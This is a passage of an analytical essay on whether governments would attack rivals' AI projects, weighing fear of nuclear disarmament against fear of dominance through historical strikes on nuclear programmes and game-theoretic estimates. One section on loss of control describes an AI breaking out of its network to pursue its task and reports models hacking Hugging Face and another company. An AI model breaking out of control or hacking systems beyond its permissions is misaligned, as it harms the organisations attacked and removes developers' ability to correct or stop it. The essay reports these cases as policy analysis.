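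The earlier growth example shows how quickly a fear of dominance could turn into a fear of disarmament. If a programme of sensors and interceptors would take 10 per cent of the leader's output today, ten years of growth at 20 per cent a year would cut that share to 1.6 per cent. If military hardware also became ten times cheaper, as the AI Frontiers article predicts, the share would fall below 0.2 per cent. Over that decade, the follower would see a disarming strike become easily affordable for its rival.

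Leaders may not need to separate the two fears before acting on them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney asks whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI). Delaney counts either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's position as a great power as near-total disempowerment. A working nuclear deterrent would do more to prevent the first than the second, but leaders who expected one or the other would not have to decide which before acting.

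Together, the two fears can justify a preventive attack that neither would justify alone. Under the threshold rule in the earlier example, an overt strike on a programme that would otherwise succeed was worthwhile only if it prevented a loss of more than about 42. Suppose leaders expect the rival's superintelligence to subordinate them, which they count as a loss of 30, and see a 20 per cent chance that it will also disarm them, which would bring the total loss to 100. Neither the loss of 30 from subordination nor the expected loss of 20 from the risk of disarmament reaches the threshold. Considered together, they give an expected loss of 44 (80 per cent of 30 plus 20 per cent of 100), which is slightly above it.

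Removing either fear would have prevented such a strike, so there is no point in asking which one caused it. If the state's submarines had been better protected, its leaders would not have attacked, even though they feared subordination more than disarmament.

### What an intelligence service could see

Leaders may be able to tell the two fears apart because disarming a nuclear rival would take hardware. A superintelligence that had worked out how to find every submarine would still need sensors in the water and weapons close enough to use. Fearon expects a delay between an AI's ideas and their military use, and a threatened state could use that time to watch for this equipment. The table lists some developments an intelligence service might look for.

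| Development | What outsiders could see | Fear it would support |
|---|---|---|
| New sensors in the oceans or in orbit | Ships, cables, rocket launches | Disarmament |
| Large-scale missile defence | Factories, launches, interception tests | Disarmament |
| Mass production of drones and missiles | Factories, military exercises | Either |
| Intrusion into launch-order systems | Perhaps nothing until the rival uses it | Disarmament |
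| Better analysis of existing sensor data | Almost nothing | Disarmament |
| Rapid economic growth | Output, trade, electricity use | Dominance first, disarmament later |
| Training of more powerful models | Data centres and chips, but not their purpose | Either |

If a rival was building no interceptors and no new sensors, a government could be fairly confident that its missiles would still get through and that its submarines were still hard to find. It could be less confident of detecting a threat from better software. The United States already has accurate missiles and thousands of warheads, so much of what it still needs for a disarming strike is knowledge of where the targets are at a given moment. Better analysis of existing data could supply some of that knowledge, and Winter-Levy warned that a rival might not notice the improvement. The defender also cannot count on a test as a warning,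 because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike in full.

Inspections would not easily supply the missing information. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, note that military ships and aircraft are fairly easy to tell from civilian ones, but military and commercial AI can be practically identical. Telling them apart would require inspections so close that they would expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. A rival would then know which systems the armed forces were using, but not what a civilian research model might contribute to the next weapon.

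Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and another contributor, suggests that states account for their computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so a state could show how it had used most of its chips and reduce the unexplained remainder, which Brundage calls "dark compute". This would ease fear of a secret project more than fear of a declared project with frightening results.

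Spies might learn more than inspectors. Delaney thinks China could probably follow technical progress inside American AI projects, because their security is unlikely to be good enough to keep spies out. But predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than tracking its development. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem less convinced than their American counterparts that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore know a great deal about an American project and still misjudge its consequences.

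A government with several years could tell the two fears apart reasonably well by waiting to see what its rival built. If it expected an intelligence recursion to finish within months, it would have to guess, and the most pessimistic guess would be nuclear disarmament.

### Strategic reality and leaders' beliefs

Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders expect AGI to do matters more for deterrence than what it can really do. Leaders could order an attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible, or they could ignore a real threat. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely for as long as they did so.

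Much of what leaders hear about AI comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. Mueller notes that companies talk up AGI to attract investment, and that the American government has a small voice by comparison. Patell and Guest report that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Chinese leaders could therefore mistake a company's boast to investors for a statement of American national strategy.

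Patell and Guest also distinguish three claims that an adversary may doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. Leaders who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. If a dramatic breakthrough convinced them that such an advantage was possible, the figure would rise to one in four, because they would doubt only American progress and intentions. Patell and Guest warn that an adversary may expect American aims to become more aggressive as the United States nears dominance.

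Doubting that a rival has hostile intentions reduces fear of dominance less than fear of disarmament, because a rival could come to dominate other states without ever meaning to threaten their survival. Leaders might therefore think dominance much more likely than disarmament, but disarmament much worse. Which fear is greater could change with their beliefs about the rival.

Brundage writes that if a state believed a rival was close to AI that could instantly neutralise its nuclear deterrent, or give the rival unstoppable offensive cyber power, the "perceived imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming, even with incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though strictly it would be preventive. Brundage adds that a massive gap in economic growth rates might also provoke such a war, so the argument covers both fear of disarmament and fear of dominance.

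Brundage points out that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on strategic ideas, diplomacy and military contacts. AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, as it regularly does in competition between companies. This comparison is weaker for weapons than for software, because a company can overtake another by releasing a better model, but a state has to build a fleet of underwater drones. Brundage's claim about an imperative to strike also depends on the word "instantly". Leaders who believed that a rival would need ten years of construction before it could disarm them would feel no such urgency. But the claim concerns what frightened leaders might believe, and people who are told that AI has transformed one field after another within months may not carefully consider how long weapons take to build.

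### The danger of not knowing

In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger is greatest before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", states know that something powerful may be coming but are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, and may decide to strike before their position deteriorates. Kreps compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

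AI makes this kind of uncertainty worse because its progress can't be counted like missiles. It is hidden in data, private code and computing clusters. Kreps proposes shortening the dangerous period by developing AGI faster and more openly, with published test results and enough information about computing power for rivals to follow progress. AGI might then help governments simulate a crisis and see how an opponent would interpret a move. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which looks long given how fast AI has advanced since. If it arrives sooner, the period of confusion would be shorter, but there would also be less time to set up the openness that the proposal depends on.

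*Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, Brundage's chapter in the same volume, treats speed as a danger because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps expects visibility to prevent attacks, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a scenario study summarised on LessWrong, predicts that a state lagging in the race is likely to attack if AI research is highly visible or predictable. The laggard would see that its chances were shrinking and that doing nothing would end in total defeat.

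Both could be right, because openness affects the two fears differently. If a disarming strike is as far out of reach as Fearon believes, a close look at the rival's forces would relieve a government's fear for its deterrent and prevent an attack based on a false alarm. But the same look could confirm that the rival was about to leave it far behind economically, and a correct forecast of that kind can encourage an attack. The scenario study does not distinguish the fears, since it assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines who wins and that the loser loses everything. A state that expected to keep its deterrent and some of its influence would have less reason to strike when it saw the rival pulling ahead.

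Kreps also acknowledges that a state that is open about its AI work may lose its advantage if the other hides its best work. Unlike missiles, code can be copied or concealed, and a government may disclose only the parts that suit it. A rival that already suspects deception might not believe even an honest disclosure.

### Fear that nobody will control the AI

A state might attack because it expects its rival to build superintelligence and then lose control of it. Brundage describes loss of control as AI systems acting against human intentions when people can no longer correct them or shut them down. An AI set to work on mathematics, for example, might break out of its computer network without hating anyone, simply to pursue that work with less interference. Delaney notes that a superintelligence the United States failed to control could disempower both the United States and China, which would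 be no better for China than American dominance.

Governments had more to worry about after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Meta announced in August that its AI had also hacked another company. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls and cyber security, criticises some of these announcements for describing the models as outside their developer's control. An AI can break a rule during a test without being anywhere near able to resist every attempt to stop it. But the incidents make it harder to dismiss the danger as purely theoretical. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

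Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to fear each other's loss of control over AI. If Britain, a close American ally with a much smaller economy, were about to build a superintelligence that it could not control, Washington would have reason to stop it. Britain's goodwill and military weakness would not reduce the danger, which would come from the AI itself. A weak developer might be more worrying if it neglected safety to catch up. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for a middle power's decision to side with a superpower and hope that it wins the race. The smaller state would still depend on its patron to keep control of the AI, and a failure would be irreversible for both.

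Losing control could also be worse than either disarmament or dominance. If leaders thought it would be twice as bad as nuclear war, the overt strike in the earlier example would be worthwhile if they put the chance of losing control at about 21 per cent or more. This assumes the strike would prevent the disaster. If it stopped a careful developer and left a careless one in the lead, it could increase the risk.

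The fear of losing control of AI also makes it harder to tell why a state is threatening to attack. Suppose China demanded that American companies stop training their largest models and said that it feared an uncontrollable superintelligence. The demand might be sincere, or it might be a pretext for holding back a competitor. China's treatment of its own laboratories would offer some evidence. A government that feared only loss of control should be willing to stop its own dangerous projects too, while one mainly afraid of a rival's dominance would want to keep building. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown.

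Even this evidence could mislead. A government might sincerely fear loss of control and still refuse to stop first, because it also feared being dominated if the other side continued. A government that wanted only to catch up might offer a mutual pause that it meant to break. The Americans could also aggravate one fear while trying to ease another. Sharing their models with China might ease its fear of dominance, but more developers would then have powerful AI and could lose control of it. A promise to leave China's nuclear forces alone would not protect them from an AI that no longer obeyed the Americans.

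## What did states fear when they struck, or spared, rivals' weapons programmes?

Governments have been deciding whether to attack rivals' nuclear programmes since the Second World War. Like a government alarmed by a foreign AI project, they had to judge secret work from poor evidence, and an attack made sense only before the work succeeded. Many left some record of their fears, and few seem to have feared losing their own nuclear deterrent.

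### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. The earliest cases involve a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. British commandos failed to destroy it, Allied bombers set back its production by a few months, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying the heavy water away. Fuhrmann and Kreps then used statistical models to find out what made an attack more likely.

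States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a rival's nuclear programme if the two had already been in violent conflict, if the rival's government was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policies were far apart. For violent conflict, the entry on *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* in FORRT's database of replication studies lists an estimate of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. Other researchers got the same figures from the original data and code. The estimate is nearly three times its standard error, so the link is unlikely to be chance. But the strength of the link is very uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8.

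Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. The targets in their data had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the finding may not apply to attacks on the AI programmes of nuclear-armed states, where it would be alarming. It also fits poorly with some individual cases. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that American officials left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, and officials in New Delhi worried that other countries would condemn them. Perhaps such worries stop governments from carrying out attacks but not from planning them.

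There are also few cases to study. States have attacked nuclear facilities little more than a dozen times, mostly during wars they were already fighting, and nobody can count the plans that are still secret. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) knew of only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Both countries have since attacked Iran, after Iran had fired missiles directly at Israel in April and October 2024. The forecast was therefore wrong, but the link between earlier conflict and attacks held up fairly well.

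Bas and Coe emphasise timing more than hostility. They found that a programme's progress, and intelligence services' assessments of it, explained most outcomes, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative. The Initiative also summarises a study in which a country's risk of being attacked rose as it neared its first bomb and fell sharply once it had one. Most of these attacks were thinkable because the target did not yet have a bomb. The United States and China have had nuclear weapons for decades, so an attack on an AI project in either country would lack that condition. An attack on an American project would also be unusual because every non-nuclear country in Fuhrmann's survey that suffered a strike was undemocratic.

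None of these studies records whether the attacker feared for its own deterrent. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, the 2009 working-paper version of Fuhrmann and Kreps's article, states that attackers expected the target to use nuclear weapons "or engage in other offensive behavior". Only the individual cases show more about what attackers feared.

### The freedom to intervene

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some people wanted to keep it that way by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, argued in 1946 that America should destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before that state became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell mostly wanted to threaten war unless Moscow agreed to international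 control of atomic energy, but he accepted that the threat might lead to war.

Before it had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States, but by building them it could end the American monopoly and make American threats much riskier to carry out. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American officials also began to worry about a surprise attack. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to do the United States grave damage by 1954. But it rejected preventive war, partly because Soviet armies could still overrun western Europe after an all-out American bombing campaign.

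The debate over China in the early 1960s is better documented. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs it from declassified papers. President Kennedy told the National Security Council in January 1963 that a nuclear China would endanger the American position in Asia. A State Department report had already called the problem more political and psychological than military, because Asian governments might decide that communism was winning, accommodate Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington. Intelligence analysts added that China would probably expect the United States to be more reluctant to intervene on the Asian mainland.

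The United States had more than 20,000 warheads by then, and China had none. A Defense Department report described in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* warned that China could eventually have weapons capable of destroying much of the United States, and that any threat of serious conflict would then carry the risk of 100 million deaths. This was a fear that China would gain a deterrent, which is nearly the opposite of a fear that the United States would lose its own.

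Burr and Richelson show how far US planning against China's nuclear programme went. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed sabotage, raids from Taiwan, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of the North, conventional air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry whose account of a White House meeting that June mentions an "accidental drop". In September, Kennedy discussed a raid by 300 to 500 commandos with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes carrying them.

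The United States spared the Chinese programme for several reasons. The Joint Chiefs thought open force unrealistic without Soviet help, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused to discuss helping, saying that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance in Asia, because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* recounts that on 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers tentatively decided against an unprovoked strike by the United States alone. China tested its bomb a month later.

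American intelligence had misread the programme. Analysts assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou, but Baotou had no such reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. American officials believed that plant was far too small to produce enough for a weapon, when it was only months from doing so. An attack aimed mainly at Baotou would have risked war with China and left the Lanzhou plant running.

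In 1969 the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities after the two countries fought over their border, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. This is one of the few cases in which one nuclear power seriously thought about striking another. China's arsenal was small and crude and could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's, so Moscow had no reason to fear being disarmed. But it did face a hostile neighbour with a vast army and a growing ability to hit Soviet cities. Soviet threats helped bring China back to negotiations, and Soviet forces never attacked the facilities.

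Fears of losing influence to a new nuclear power may be exaggerated. Fuhrmann cites an analysis of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear states were no better than others at forcing an opponent to change its behaviour. China's first nuclear test did not drive the United States out of Asia, and President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

### A small country and a few bombs

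Israel's attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 had a more desperate motive. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built "three, four, five bombs" and brought about another Holocaust. Most experts believe that Israel already had nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed having any, and Iraq's first few bombs would probably not have prevented it from retaliating. Begin was afraid that Saddam would use the bombs anyway, and that Israel was too small to survive.

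Begin feared that deterrence would fail, rather than that Israel would lose its deterrent or be dominated. The closest parallel with AI is the fear of a superintelligence that nobody controls. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services thought the danger was less pressing and opposed the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

Israel bombed a nearly finished Syrian reactor at al Kibar in September 2007. Its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush declined, and later wrote that the US air force could have destroyed the target easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria not to retaliate, and few governments condemned the raid. The Israeli cabinet's private fears were probably much like Begin's,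 since Syria had fought Israel in several wars, but the lack of a public justification makes this harder to check.

Both raids had advantages that a strike on AI would lack. Iraq and Syria had each put the core of its programme in one place, and neither was close to a bomb. The Osiraq raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help Iraq's programme afterwards. A leading AI power would probably not depend on a foreign supplier that might withdraw after a single raid.

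### Iran, from sabotage to war

The Stuxnet computer worm damaged around a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant before security researchers found it in 2010. Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged the worm, but journalists traced it to them and reported that the Americans wanted to slow Iran down and to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb the plant. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads that Iran could not destroy, so fear for its deterrent played no part. The worm delayed the programme modestly, and Iran replaced the damaged machines.

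In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran openly, and the United States joined in nine days later. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called Iran's nuclear programme a threat to Israel's survival. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) notes that there was no evidence that Iran was building a weapon, though it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week and could probably have made the warheads within six months. The strikes appear to have disabled two enrichment plants, but most of Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium probably survived in tunnels.

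The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and American officials gave several reasons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a preemptive one, saying that Israel was about to strike, that Iran would respond by attacking American forces, and that waiting would lead to more American deaths (AFP, *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran*, 2026). President Trump also said that Iranian missiles could soon reach the United States. Michigan Public (2026) found no public intelligence to support this, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that Iran might need until 2035 to field such missiles even if it tried.

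Rubio's other argument was preventive. According to VOA's *Protecting the World from Iran's Ballistic Missile Threat* (2026), an American government account, Iran was building a conventional "shield" behind which it could pursue nuclear weapons. By Rubio's figures, Iran was making more than 100 missiles a month, while its opponents could make only six or seven interceptors. He argued that Iran would soon be able to do so much damage that nobody would dare attack its nuclear programme. In Small Wars Journal's *Rubio on Objectives in Iran* (2026), he listed Iran's air force, navy, missile launchers and weapons factories as the targets, so that Iran could "never hide behind" them to acquire a bomb.

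This is an unusually plain statement of a fear of losing freedom of action. Rubio wanted the United States to keep the option of attacking Iran later. He was not worried about America's nuclear forces, and his main worry was not that Iran would use a bomb it did not have. Public explanations of a war are not reliable evidence of private motives, but the early targets are consistent with his explanation. No nuclear facility had been hit by 2 March, according to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, although Israel later struck the Khandab reactor, as WILL's *War with Iran* reported.

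| Case | What the state deciding whether to attack feared | Was its own deterrent at risk? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1963–64 | Loss of influence and freedom to intervene in Asia | No | No attack |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A hostile neighbour with a growing arsenal | No | Threats only |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Nuclear attack on a small country | Probably not | Air strike |
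| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Probably the same | Probably not | Air strike, kept quiet |
| United States, Israel and Iran, Stuxnet | An Iranian bomb and, for Washington, an Israeli air strike | No | Covert sabotage |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | A threat to Israel's survival | Probably not | Air strikes |
| United States and Iran, 2026 | An Iran too well armed to attack | No | Air war |

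States have therefore used force without any fear of disarmament, and sometimes to prevent losses much smaller than lasting subordination. But they did so where force carried fairly little risk. In the earlier illustrative example, an overt strike on a nuclear power was never worthwhile to avoid a loss of 30. If there were no risk of nuclear war, the same strike would be worthwhile when the rival's programme had more than a 28 per cent chance of success. A government could treat Iran's missiles as a reason for war and still not attack a Chinese data centre, even if it thought the data centre more dangerous.

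### When a state feared for its own deterrent

American strategists had good reason to fear a disarming strike in the 1950s. A RAND study led by Albert Wohlstetter warned that Soviet bombers could destroy much of the American bomber force at its overseas bases. The Air Force changed how it used those bases and kept more aircraft ready to take off. The United States later put missiles in underground silos and on submarines. These measures took years and were expensive, but they didn't require attacking the Soviet Union.

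The Soviet Union had a similar worry in March 1983, when President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, some of them in space. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called it a bid to disarm the Soviet Union. The United States was also building more accurate missiles, and even a defence too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

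Moscow responded mainly with diplomacy and new weapons. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear arms if Reagan would keep SDI in the laboratory, and the talks collapsed when Reagan refused. Pavel Podvig, who has examined Soviet documents, found that the Soviet Union quickly looked for ways to avoid copying SDI and concentrated on advanced missiles and anti-satellite weapons. In 1987 it launched a prototype platform for a laser weapon, but the platform failed to reach orbit. Such a weapon could have destroyed American defences in a war, but the Soviet Union did not use force against the SDI programme itself.

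The period was still dangerous. Some Soviet aircraft in eastern Europe went on higher alert during a NATO exercise in November 1983, though historians disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to expecting an attack. In 1985 the Soviet Union began operating Perimeter, a system designed to pass on launch orders even if a first strike killed the leadership. Both steps fit the view that a state worried about its deterrent may raise the risk of accidental war without meaning to attack.

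Something similar happened more slowly in Russia after June 2002, when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both sides' missile defences. Vladimir Putin had called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia then abandoned a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on its land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented new weapons as an answer to American defences. They included a heavy missile, a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo.

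Russian officials also threatened force. In May 2012 General Nikolai Makarov, the chief of the general staff, said that Russia might preemptively destroy planned US missile defence sites in eastern Europe if the situation grew worse. The United States and its allies built sites in Romania and Poland anyway, and Russia did not attack them. Makarov may have been bluffing, or Russia may never have considered the sites dangerous enough to attack.

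These cases support Fearon's expectation that states will protect their arsenals rather than attack a rival's technology, but the support is limited because the threat in each case was slow or uncertain. SDI never came close to stopping a Soviet attack, and a few dozen American interceptors could not stop a Russian one. No government has yet had strong reason to believe that a rival would be able to disarm it within months, before a countermeasure was ready, so nobody knows whether a government in that position would attack.

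### Wars from fear of decline

Great powers have started much larger wars when they expected to fall behind. In 1914 Russia was expanding its army and building railways to mobilise faster, and it expected to finish around 1917. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could mobilise, so faster Russian mobilisation would ruin its war plan. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war while Germany could still win.

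Historians disagree about how much this fear explains. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war more to make their country dominant in Europe and the world than to escape another country's dominance. The political scientist Dale Copeland gives far more weight to the fear of Russia's rise. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility among several governments and describes leaders who misjudged one another and did not foresee where their decisions would lead. The evidence that German leaders privately feared Russia is also imperfect. Jagow wrote from memory after Germany had lost, and scholars have questioned the diary that records Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's gloom about Russian power in July 1914.

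Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 was even more clearly driven by the fear that waiting would weaken its position. Washington had cut off the oil on which the Japanese navy relied, and the navy's reserves would last less than two years in a war. The United States had also begun a huge shipbuilding programme. Japanese planners thought their fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American fleet, and expected that to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. They knew that the American economy was several times larger than theirs, and they did not expect to conquer the United States. They hoped to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the western Pacific and wear down America's will to fight.

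Some historians think economic pressure had cornered Japan. Others stress that the United States imposed the embargo because of Japan's expansion in China and Indochina, and that Japan could have regained its oil supply by withdrawing. Japanese leaders believed such a retreat would end their country's position as a great power. They chose a war they would probably lose over a peace in which Japan would have been secure at home but subordinate to other powers. Writers on AI describe a very similar position when they discuss a rival's dominance.

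Before nuclear weapons, however, governments had little reason to separate that fear from the fear of being unable to defend themselves. A much stronger Russia could have invaded Germany as well as forced it to make concessions. Germany and Japan had no arsenal that would have kept them safe after they fell behind, so their decisions cannot show whether relative decline alone would have been enough to make them attack.

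The Soviet Union had a secure nuclear deterrent when it fell behind in the 1980s. Its leaders saw their economy stagnate while the United States and its allies moved ahead in electronics and computing, yet they gave up eastern Europe in 1989 without attacking the countries that had overtaken them. Nuclear weapons were not the only reason for this restraint. Gorbachev hoped that better relations with the West would help reform succeed, and the decline came more from the Soviet economy than from any foreign project that Moscow could have bombed. Still, the case weakens the claim that fear of dominance is enough to drive a nuclear power to war.

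### AI projects and data centres as targets

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell's proposal and American plans against China as precedents for attacks on AI projects. In both cases the states considered an attack and decided against it, although their opponents had no usable nuclear arsenal. These cases show that serious people can come to support extreme measures when a rival is about to become stronger, but they suggest at least as much that the United States and China would now refrain from attacking each other's AI programmes.

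AI is also a large civilian industry, but that would not necessarily protect it from attack. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor even though it was officially civilian and under international safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s. However, a reactor has limited uses and inspectors can measure its fuel, whereas an AI data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the attacker's own companies at the same time.

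Data centres have become targets in war. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon sites in March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and disrupted banking, payments and delivery services. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran attacked the Bahrain site to identify the centre's role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is unclear whether the strikes affected any military work.

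Kahn reports that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. But Microsoft said in 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack on Ukraine had targeted a government data centre. Microsoft and Ukrainian officials had by then begun moving the government's data to servers abroad, which limited what such an attack could achieve.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed in July 2026 to have destroyed the central infrastructure of Amazon's data centre in Bahrain. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that they called the attack retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, and that Amazon's service dashboard did not confirm the damage. Iran was already at war with the United States, and neither country it struck in has nuclear weapons. Iran cited the enemy's current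 use of the computers and revenge for an earlier attack, not fear that Amazon's customers might one day build a more powerful AI there.

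## What do models, games and expert estimates say about attacks on AI projects?

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to stop the rival becoming too powerful, so estimates of the chance of such an attack have to rely on expert judgement, game theory, or exercises in which people play national leaders. Most of this work was not designed to compare fear of disarmament with fear of dominance. But every model or game includes an assumption about what the losing state would lose, and that assumption often determines the result.

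### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

Burdette and Demelash apply the theory of preventive war to AGI. Their framework has four variables, quoted in full by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*. The first three are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, and what the attacker would lose by it. These correspond roughly to the terms of the threshold rule described earlier. The fourth is how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. This includes excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as armed conflict, so leaders could have a reason to attack even if they never expected an invasion.

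Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Explosive growth mainly gives rivals reason to fear dominance, while a decisive military advantage might include the ability to disarm a nuclear power. In the most extreme case, leaders might attack because they expect to be at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and think force can prevent this without a general war. A state with a working nuclear deterrent is not at its enemies' mercy, so this case seems to require that leaders have lost their deterrent or stopped trusting it.

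Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Another version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks. An attack can be much smaller than a war, so a low probability of war does not mean that sabotage is unlikely.

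A state that alone has AGI has no immediate reason to fear for its nuclear deterrent. Yet if Burdette and Demelash are right, that state is more likely to attack than its rival, whose deterrent is less safe. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only fear of disarmament could lead to an attack.

However, the state with the monopoly might be less afraid than its rival and still be more likely to attack, because it has a better opportunity. In the earlier example, an overt strike was never worthwhile to avoid a loss of 30. Suppose that AGI helps its owner to find targets and deter retaliation, so that the chance of success rises from 60 to 90 per cent and the nuclear risk falls from 20 to 5 per cent. The expected loss from striking then falls from 25 to 10, and the strike prevents a loss of up to 27. It becomes worthwhile if the rival would otherwise have more than a 37 per cent chance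 of getting AGI.

The state with the monopoly would also know more about what AGI can do, because it would have seen some of the results, whereas leaders have to guess before anyone has AGI. This difference may be less sharp in practice. CNAS divides the race into phases, including one in which a state is close to AGI and another in which it alone has AGI, but warns that these could blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor visible. China might then attack to prevent an American monopoly that Washington believed already existed.

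Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy strategic victories, because war is highly competitive and opponents adapt. If policymakers accept this, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. But the argument is about victory on the battlefield, so it does little to reassure a government that expects to lose its position through trade or hacking.

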